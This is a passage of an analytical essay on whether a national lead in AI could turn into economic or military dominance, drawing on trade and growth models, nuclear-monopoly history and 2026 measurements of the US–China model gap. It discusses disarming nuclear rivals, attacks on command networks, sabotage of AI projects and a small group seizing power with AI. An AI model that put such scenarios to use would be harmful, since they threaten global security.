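In the simple version of the argument, countries neither trade nor copy one another. Davidson thinks trade changes who can win, because countries that trade extensively grow as one economic unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

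He considers this plausible for a country that leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 70 percent of the world total. The same increase would give China about two-thirds. The United States and its allies, including the European Union and Japan, already produce slightly more than half of world output.

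The comparison with Britain only weakly supports such a large share. Britain grew eightfold relative to others over 400 years, but it started with such a tiny part of the world economy that it still produced less than a tenth of world output, and no single country in this example came close to half.

The Trump administration has also compared AI to the Industrial Revolution. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how industrialising nations began to grow faster than the rest of the world. According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), the report's main purpose was to document a growing divide between wealthy countries that can invest in AI and developing ones that may fall behind. The Industrial Revolution is good precedent for a gap between countries that adopt a technology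 and countries that don't. It is little evidence that a lead over other adopters will last, because Germany and the United States industrialised after Britain and both overtook it.

Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others for some essential goods. No country can make advanced chips alone. To do so, the United States would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But the leader would keep its share of world output and still be on course to outgrow the others.

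He thinks a country might accept that cost if its economy were doubling every year or faster, because it would soon recover. The threat to stop trading might also be enough to win better terms. He considers a gradual separation more likely than a sudden one, since the leader's output would never have to fall.

Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being outgrown themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. The 51 might foresee this and refuse to begin. However, a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

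### Why copying remains the main objection

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader most convincing. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that already existed. A leader in AI could try to prevent copying, but its companies would want to sell their technology abroad.

Each sale would make the leader richer but also help other countries catch up. A company would count the income, but not the lasting loss to its country's share of world output. The government would therefore have to block deals that both buyer and seller wanted, accepting lower output in the short term to gain a larger share of world output later.

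Manufacturing would make it harder for a lead to compound. Davidson imagines American AI teaching German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. Since most factories are outside the United States, he expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen there too, even if the United States has a large lead in AI.

He tentatively concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He is unsure whether either would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led alliance that extends its controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also do it, because AI could help the group control the government and the economy. A democracy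 that did this alone would have to shut out other democracies and make its own people poorer for a time.

This verdict conflicts with the RAND results less than it first appears to. Sytsma includes copying in the *λ* terms and finds that an economic lead can grow despite copying, but seldom to a hundredfold without an intelligence explosion. Davidson gets a much larger gap by assuming that growth keeps accelerating, but finds that copying might prevent that gap.

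### When software progress ends before industrial growth

Kokotajlo thinks copying would be too slow to matter. He argued that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it was six months ahead in an intelligence explosion, progressed at 100 times the normal speed, and faced no attack or blockade. At that speed, six months would bring 50 years of normal progress. He withdrew a version in which the United States had more than ten times Israel's compute, because he thought the United States would catch up quickly.

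Davidson agreed that a leader could win this way, but only if it had most of the world's useful physical capital by the time software progress levelled off and its rivals obtained equally good AI.

The time needed to build up that much capital depends on the leader's starting share and on how quickly its factories and robots can reproduce themselves. We calculated the following figures on an assumption that favours the leader, which is that the rest of the world's capital does not grow.

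| Leader's starting share of world capital | Growth needed to match everyone else | Time needed if capital doubles yearly | Doubling time needed to finish in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3 times | 19 months | 3.8 months |
| 20 percent | 4 times | 2 years | 3 months |
| 1 percent | 99 times | 6.6 years | 4 weeks |
| 0.25 percent | 400 times | 8.6 years | 3 weeks |

Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that speed, even a country with a quarter of the world's capital could not reach half during a six-month lead. Kokotajlo expects software and industrial progress to overlap, so the leader would have advanced factories before its rivals obtained comparable AI. Davidson doubts that capital would double in less than three months so soon after software progress ended. He thinks such fast growth would be more plausible if the software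 explosion came later, because robots would have had more time to improve.

The last row of the table is close to Davidson's example of a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company has nine months before it loses its monopoly on advanced AI, so its capital would have to double every month to catch up. Davidson initially thought this was unlikely. He later decided it was more plausible if the company started with the AI that exists at the end of a software explosion instead of the first AGI, but he still considers it unlikely.

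Existing companies could slow the leader further. Davidson points out that ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any new machines, because it could wait six months and deal with the leader's rival. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, steal its data or work directly with its suppliers. Davidson replies that ASML keeps some knowledge offline and in employees' heads, and that copying its factories would take many months. Gradual AI progress would leave the leader with fewer ways to bypass such a company and give rivals more time to offer it a better deal.

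Outgrowing the world would not by itself make the lead permanent, because other countries could still catch up once technology reached its limits. Davidson suggests that a leader might prevent this by claiming resources in space while still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system's available energy, and would keep that share after everyone had the same technology. Other countries would have strong reasons to stop it before then, but Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his argument.

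## Can a lead in AI be turned into military dominance?

Even a far richer country can't dictate to a rival that has nuclear weapons. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States has limited influence on the issues Russian leaders care about most, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the country leading in AI would have to turn its better AI into a military force that removes this threat before followers obtain similar AI.

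### From design to deployment

A military must design a new weapon, test it, produce it in quantity and train its forces to use it. Faster AI research mainly shortens the design stage. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear analyst Austin Long expects AI to speed up warhead design, but only for countries with plenty of data on how warheads perform. The United States has the most, from decades of nuclear tests. China has the computers but far fewer tests to learn from, so it would have to obtain data elsewhere or resume full-scale testing. A country that used its AI lead to invent a new kind of weapon would have no test data, so it would need time to build and test prototypes.

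AI could also make military hardware cheaper. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s it could cut development and production costs tenfold, even without better robots. His evidence includes the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and another 21 to 22 percent on administration, and most of this pays for intellectual work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent covers production, including technicians, materials and components.

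If AI made research and administration free, these companies' total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks components would become cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the price includes so much design and testing. A large reduction is therefore plausible, but tenfold is optimistic.

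Lower costs do not guarantee fast production. Acton and Panda (2026) report in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* that the United States wants to make 80 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, a year. Los Alamos, one of the two sites meant to produce them, has recently made fewer than ten a year. In some years of the Cold War, the country made between 1,000 and 2,000. Acton and Panda think expanding nuclear production would take decades even with unlimited money, partly because so few people have the skills. AI could ease the skills shortage sooner than it could replace plants and shipyards.

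The leader's AI advantage must last long enough for its factories to use it. If the leader's arms industry doubled every year, which is Davidson's estimate for physical capital in general, it would grow by only about 40 percent during a six-month lead.

Software needs no new factories, so a leader could use better AI to break into networks or search satellite images within weeks. Its forces would still have to adopt it, though. Dotterrer notes in his Modern War Institute article that the Defense Department wants to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their release, but that many of these models must run on ships, aircraft and remote bases with little computing power and unreliable connections.

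### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates it from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. According to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data, the American air force asked soon after the war for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when the United States had material for one or two.

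The Past's *The ultimate arms race* gives the size of the stockpile in later years:

| Date | American bombs |
|---|---|
| End of 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| End of 1948 | 50 |
| Summer 1950 | 299 |

Planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The United States still had fewer than that almost a year after its nuclear monopoly ended. It also had too few trained teams to assemble its bombs. A witness recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947.

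In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that the Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before the United States. He is less sure that being first mattered as much in the Cold War.

The monopoly did give Western countries some protection afterwards. Warren and Siracusa (2021), in *The End of the U.S. Nuclear Monopoly*, write that all Western military strategies against a Soviet attack relied on it. But the monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obedient. In 1946 the United States offered to scrap its bombs once an international agency controlled uranium mining and other dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union resisted the plan, according to a history from Harvard's Belfer Center, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

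Historians disagree about how far American leaders tried to use the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. Gar Alperovitz argued in 1965 that they dropped it on Japan largely to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Barton Bernstein argued that they would have used it anyway to end the war, and saw its effect on the Soviet Union as a bonus.

The United States' failure to use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb also has more than one explanation. Winter-Levy emphasises restraint. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want another war. Judging by the stockpile figures, they also seem to have had too few bombs for most of the period. A more ruthless country might have dominated if restraint was the main reason, but if the main reason was the shortage of bombs, a leader in AI would need to produce its weapons much faster than the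 United States produced bombs.

The United States did not know how long its nuclear monopoly would last. American estimates varied widely, and the Soviet test surprised even those who had roughly predicted its date. A leader in AI could be equally unsure, which would make it risky to plan an attack that took years to prepare.

### When military gains take decades

Nuclear weapons may be a poor model for AI because they have so few uses. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI to electricity instead. Both are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread throughout the economy and become more useful as other technologies adapt to them. Ding and Dafoe expect such technologies to strengthen armed forces through many separate applications and higher industrial output, but only after a long delay.

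The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s. By 1914, about half its battle fleet had a system for firing a ship's guns together from a central director. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar became important in the Second World War, half a century after the experiments behind it. The electric death rays that many people had predicted never arrived. If AI follows the same timetable, its largest military effects could come as late as the 2050s, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s.

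Followers do not necessarily catch up when adoption is slow. Ding and Dafoe use the example of Russia to dispute other scholars' argument that commercial technologies spread quickly and so even out military power. Russia pioneered radio jamming in battle in 1904 but had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans had access to detailed Russian orders because of Russia's poor equipment and encryption, and they captured 100,000 men. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which required a narrower set of skills.

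By this account, even a slow takeoff could give one country a lasting military advantage. It would go to the country with the most engineers and companies able to apply AI, which might not be the one with the best model.

The forecast of the 2050s is based on one historical case, the adoption of electricity. Advanced AI could shorten the delay by redesigning equipment and writing the software for it, whereas electric motors could not help engineers work out how to use them. AI would do less to overcome resistance from officers who don't want to lose authority. In a fast takeoff, a leader might therefore have extremely capable AI for months while its armed forces were still learning to use an earlier version.

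### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe three ways to take this capability away from a rival: destroy all its nuclear weapons, cut its forces off from their commanders, or intercept the missiles that survive.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean and radar barely penetrates seawater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. But a rival could jam the sensors, destroy those near its coast or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

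AI looks more promising for finding the trucks that carry some Chinese and Russian missiles. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can study, and AI could greatly reduce the area it has to search. But China and Russia could again respond with cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, netting over roads and faster driving. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than detection.

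Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command networks the most plausible route, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker cannot safely test its malware on the real network, because the rival might detect the test and conclude that a war had begun. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automated system that could enable a launch after the country's leaders were dead.

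Missile defence would have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help track missiles and design interceptors, but it would not stop a rival from delivering nuclear weapons by other means, such as Poseidon, the long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia is developing.

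The attacker must be almost certain of destroying each target, because there are many targets and missing even one could be catastrophic. Suppose a rival has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.4 percent | 5.5 |
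| 99 percent | 33 percent | 1.1 |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent | 0.1 |
| 99.99 percent | 99 percent | 0.01 |

One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice, the launchers' chances of survival would not be independent, because one convincing type of decoy could save many of them at once. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation, so it would have little evidence that its estimate of 99.9 percent was right.

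Strategists disagree about whether the attack must be perfect. China had just over 600 warheads in 2024, so an attack that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave about 30. Most academics think 30 would be enough to deter any sane government. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, the country leading in AI could gain bargaining power from it without being able to disarm its rival completely. Acton and Panda point out that there is little evidence to settle the matter because nobody has used a nuclear weapon for eighty years.

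### The case that a large lead could be enough

Pimpale thinks that deterrence has survived because disarming a rival costs too much, and that AI could change this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses any race to build more. If AI reduced the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would win.

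This example requires a hundredfold reduction in cost, but Pimpale predicts a tenfold one, which would make each interceptor cost as much as a missile. The United States has historically needed several interceptors to reliably destroy one warhead, so it would still spend more than its rival. A leader that had become many times richer might be able to afford this.

Pimpale also expects the leader to build fleets of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines. He accepts that the satellites would detect submarines only some of the time, so underwater drones would have to follow them. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands and make political leaders more willing to order one. Rivals would see the satellites and interceptors being launched, but he argues that each countermeasure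 could cost them more than the leader would spend to overcome it.

Rivals would find it much harder to see the leader improving its analysis of data it already collects. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals adapt. A fast takeoff makes it more likely that rivals will adapt too slowly. They may not use even cheap decoys in time if they don't know the leader's AI can find their launchers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this could open "windows of vulnerability".

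They still expect the leader's own institutions to move slowly. Its forces would have to test the system and rewrite their plans, and a president would have to trust that an AI had found every Chinese weapon. Aschenbrenner imagines weapons that would make a nuclear first strike unnecessary, such as swarms of mouse-sized drones that secretly find and sabotage a rival's nuclear forces. Nobody can rule out such inventions, but the leader would still have to build and deploy them and be confident that they had reached every target.

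### What a follower could do before the window closes

A follower that expected to lose its deterrent would have strong reasons to act first. It could build more weapons, as China is already doing. The Chinese arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2019 to just over 600 in 2024, and the American government expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. American planners generally assign two warheads to each missile silo, so every new silo increases the number of warheads the leader needs.

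The follower could also attack the AI project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each country would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. It would start with covert interference and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed. If the threat worked, a leader could not turn its lead into dominance, because rivals would disable its best AI project whenever it came close.

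The follower may not notice a breakthrough in time to respond. The destruction of Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb to the world, but Ankit Panda warns in the Federation of American Scientists report that news of an equivalent AI breakthrough might not spread immediately. Pimpale writes that sabotage works only early, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained sufficiently capable AI. The follower would therefore have to act when it had the least evidence of a threat.

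The trailing state might also hesitate because, as Winter-Levy observes, governments know what nuclear war looks like but are very unsure how bad it would be to lose an AI race. A leader might therefore doubt that its rival would risk nuclear war to avoid losing. If the leader guessed wrong, the result could be the preventive war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list among the dangers of racing. They think this is most likely when the leader cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

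A slow takeoff gives followers years to detect a threat, sabotage the leader or strengthen their arsenals. A fast takeoff could leave them too little time, so the leader could gain more, but followers who expect one have reason to attack before the leader is far ahead. Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign a treaty limiting its satellites, interceptors or military AI, because only the follower would gain. A credible threat of sabotage would give the leader a reason to sign.

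## How large is the lead now, and how fast is AI progressing?

In 2026 the best American models were roughly four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on the tests and how the testers counted the months. The United States also had seven to nine times as much compute as China. Progress at the leading American companies sped up, so a month of lead may now be worth more than it was in 2024.

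### The gap in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of this index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The two comparisons overlap because most of the best open models are Chinese. Open models were an average of four months behind the leading model between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. To get the 2026 figure, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and counted back to the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better.

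Epoch's rule favors the trailing open models. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as level with the leading model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap grows to six months.

The size of the lead depends on how it is measured. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. K2.6 could be called eight months behind, since GPT-5 was eight months old by then. Five months is an equally reasonable answer, since Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's level five months earlier.

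The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged leading American models by about eight months. In April, it ran V4 on nine tests of hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI estimated every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, giving the five subjects equal weight. V4 performed level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The strongest American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task, so it would solve about 93 percent of tasks on which V4 had an even chance.

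DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100 percent | 97 percent |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 percent | 90 percent |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 percent | 74 percent |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 percent | 44 percent |
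| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 percent | 46 percent |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 percent | 32 percent |

V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, where the best models score close to full marks. It falls far behind on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which CAISI ran on private questions. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 look weak.

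Other accounts find almost no gap, partly because scores are near the maximum. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A small percentage gap can still represent a long time. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 is only 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro, which was released the same week, but at the frontier's average pace since late 2024, a gap of that size takes more than six months to cover.

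Claims that China had caught up were loudest in July, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) in a ranking by Arena, which asks people to choose between models' answers. K3 also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, at 40 percent lower cost.

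A week later, the British and American testing institutes compared K3's hacking ability with that of the best American models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 real software flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on about 20. K3 may have been level with them at designing web pages but many months behind at breaking into networks, which matters more to a military lead.

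Even in hacking, the lag has shortened. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The lag was somewhat longer on extended attacks than on short, narrow tasks.

The most recent estimate is from November 2026, when the China analyst Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Wang gives the figure in an essay without presenting a new measurement, but it is close to the results from CAISI and from Epoch's stricter rule.

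### What public tests miss

Epoch gives two reasons why its figure for open models may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. And the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models.

Counting unreleased models could change the estimated lead a great deal. If an American company used each new model internally for three months before releasing it, while its Chinese rival released everything immediately, a public lag of seven months would be a true lag of ten. Parrack notes that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, so at least one American model was never included in the public comparison. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have less reason to when they are trying to win users from the leader.

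Public tests also cannot show how much of China's AI capability depends on access to American technology. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The American-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, spying, returning researchers, purchased training environments and the use of American models in research. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The same division matters if the leader speeds up and stops selling its best models, since China would then lose some of this help and might fall further behind.

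### The gap in compute

Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, while Parrack estimates nine times and Alexander ten. Wang thinks the gap is still widening, because American laboratories get the newest chips while Chinese ones have to rent or smuggle them. The Chinese government also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and Wang expects it will take at least another decade for those to come close to the leading American designs.

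China has a large advantage in electricity. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. Wang used to think this ability to build gave China the better long-term position, provided it could solve its chip shortage. Over the past year Wang has come to doubt this, partly because the shortage has worsened and partly because China's technology companies face a weak economy and a government that can turn on them.

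Parrack argues that America's real advantage is compute, which a rival can't copy and which matters more than a research lead of a few months. Compute can run more automated researchers and experiments, or more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces.

The first use depends on the gap between individual laboratories, which is smaller than the gap between countries. By Parrack's figures, an American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research only 1.9 times as fast, because parallel teams repeat each other's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

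The figure of 1.9 is about the square root of 3.5. This corresponds to setting *λ*, the exponent that accounts for effort wasted when work is done in parallel, to about 0.5 in the research equation above. Nobody knows the right value of *λ*. An exponent of 0.3 would make the American laboratory 1.5 times as fast, and 0.7 would make it 2.4 times as fast.

The second use of compute doesn't require a lead in research. With equally good AI, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers as China. Parrack adds that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. That figure assumes only one American project matches China's research budget. If four American companies each did, the ratio would fall to 14.

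Parrack considers three objections to relying on compute.

*China might pool its compute when the United States can't.* Suppose the largest Chinese laboratory has a fifth of China's compute. If the leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much, it has 70 percent of China's total, and a national project that pooled all of China's compute would have 1.4 times as much as the American laboratory. The United States would keep its ninefold advantage in total compute but lose its advantage in research speed, unless its companies pooled their chips or shared their results.

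*Export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down.* This is a serious worry on Wang's account, because China's main constraint is chips, and it already has the electricity to run them. If smuggling or a change in American policy let China get enough chips, it could build data centres quickly. But if Wang is right about China's domestic chips, it would still need to buy most of its chips from abroad for at least a decade.

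*The faster software improves, the shorter the lead China would need to offset the United States' advantage in compute.* Better software does more with each chip. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimated, China could cancel a ninefold advantage in compute by being about 19 months ahead in software. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, just over three months would be enough. So Parrack's claim that compute matters more than months of lead is strongest when progress is slow. In a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months could be worth as much as all the extra chips, although the side with more chips would also be more likely to gain that lead.

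### Signs that progress has sped up

According to Epoch AI, the frontier score on its index rose by 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by a steady 14 points a year afterward. A related Epoch AI analysis found a similar speed-up on three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Progress may therefore have accelerated most in the skills that companies chose to train.

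The strongest evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

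Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

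Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That reason implies that Anthropic believes it has knowledge its rivals lack.

The acceleration also looked smaller when METR included models from all developers, with progress 1.4 times as fast as before. The difference arises either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

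The blogger nostalgebraist proposes another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it started training reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later, in which case each company sped up once and the frontier did not speed up twice. Anthropic's speedup would then be one American company catching up with another, and weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

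dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and reached a middle position. The data fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had rejected a jump alone as an explanation for the scores, but dprkay's version also includes some lasting acceleration.

OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case code from OpenAI's own software. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that,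 about seven times as fast.

Models with similar loss can differ in capability, so a sevenfold change in loss does not mean that capability is rising seven times as fast. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on that stage. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

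METR has also noticed that OpenAI's loss breaks sharply from its earlier trend, while Epoch's index and another called MCI do not. In December, METR researchers hypothesized that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Their note had less review than METR's usual reports.

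The fall in loss may also have a mundane explanation. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had struggled for two years to make pretraining work at a larger scale. In March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president described as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then have used chips it had accumulated in the meantime to train larger models in quick succession. If so, the loss should soon go back to falling more slowly, whereas if AI is doing more of the research, the loss could keep falling quickly or its fall could speed up again.

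Better measurements may not settle the matter soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to test as they improve.

### Which takeoff does this suggest?

At double the old pace, a company takes a year to make what used to be two years of progress, which is far slower than a takeoff lasting weeks. The published trends are straight lines with a single bend, as a one-time improvement would produce. In an intelligence explosion, the line would keep getting steeper, but a year or less of data after each bend is too little to show whether it will.

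The companies expect more. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which the company can meet by either observing enough acceleration or expecting it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its acceleration threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed current models do. The statement is therefore a forecast by a well-informed company, and adds little to METR's measurements. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of advances in training methods could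 come as early as 2027.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved towards this view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel hosted later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at only about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

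Most of this disagreement is about timelines. Patel's dates leave about two years between automating AI research and surpassing experts everywhere. That would be slower than Bostrom's fast takeoff and much faster than his slow one. Erdil's later date does not by itself imply a slower takeoff.

### A steady lag with faster progress

If progress accelerates while the lag stays constant in months, the gap in capability grows. If the lag gets longer, the leader's advantage grows in both time and capability. If the lag gets shorter, capabilities are reaching followers sooner, but the gap in capability can still grow if progress accelerates by more than the lag shrinks.

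On Epoch's index, a seven-month lag was worth 3.5 points when the frontier rose by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, it is worth about 8. The scores of leading models released within two weeks of each other fit this fairly well:

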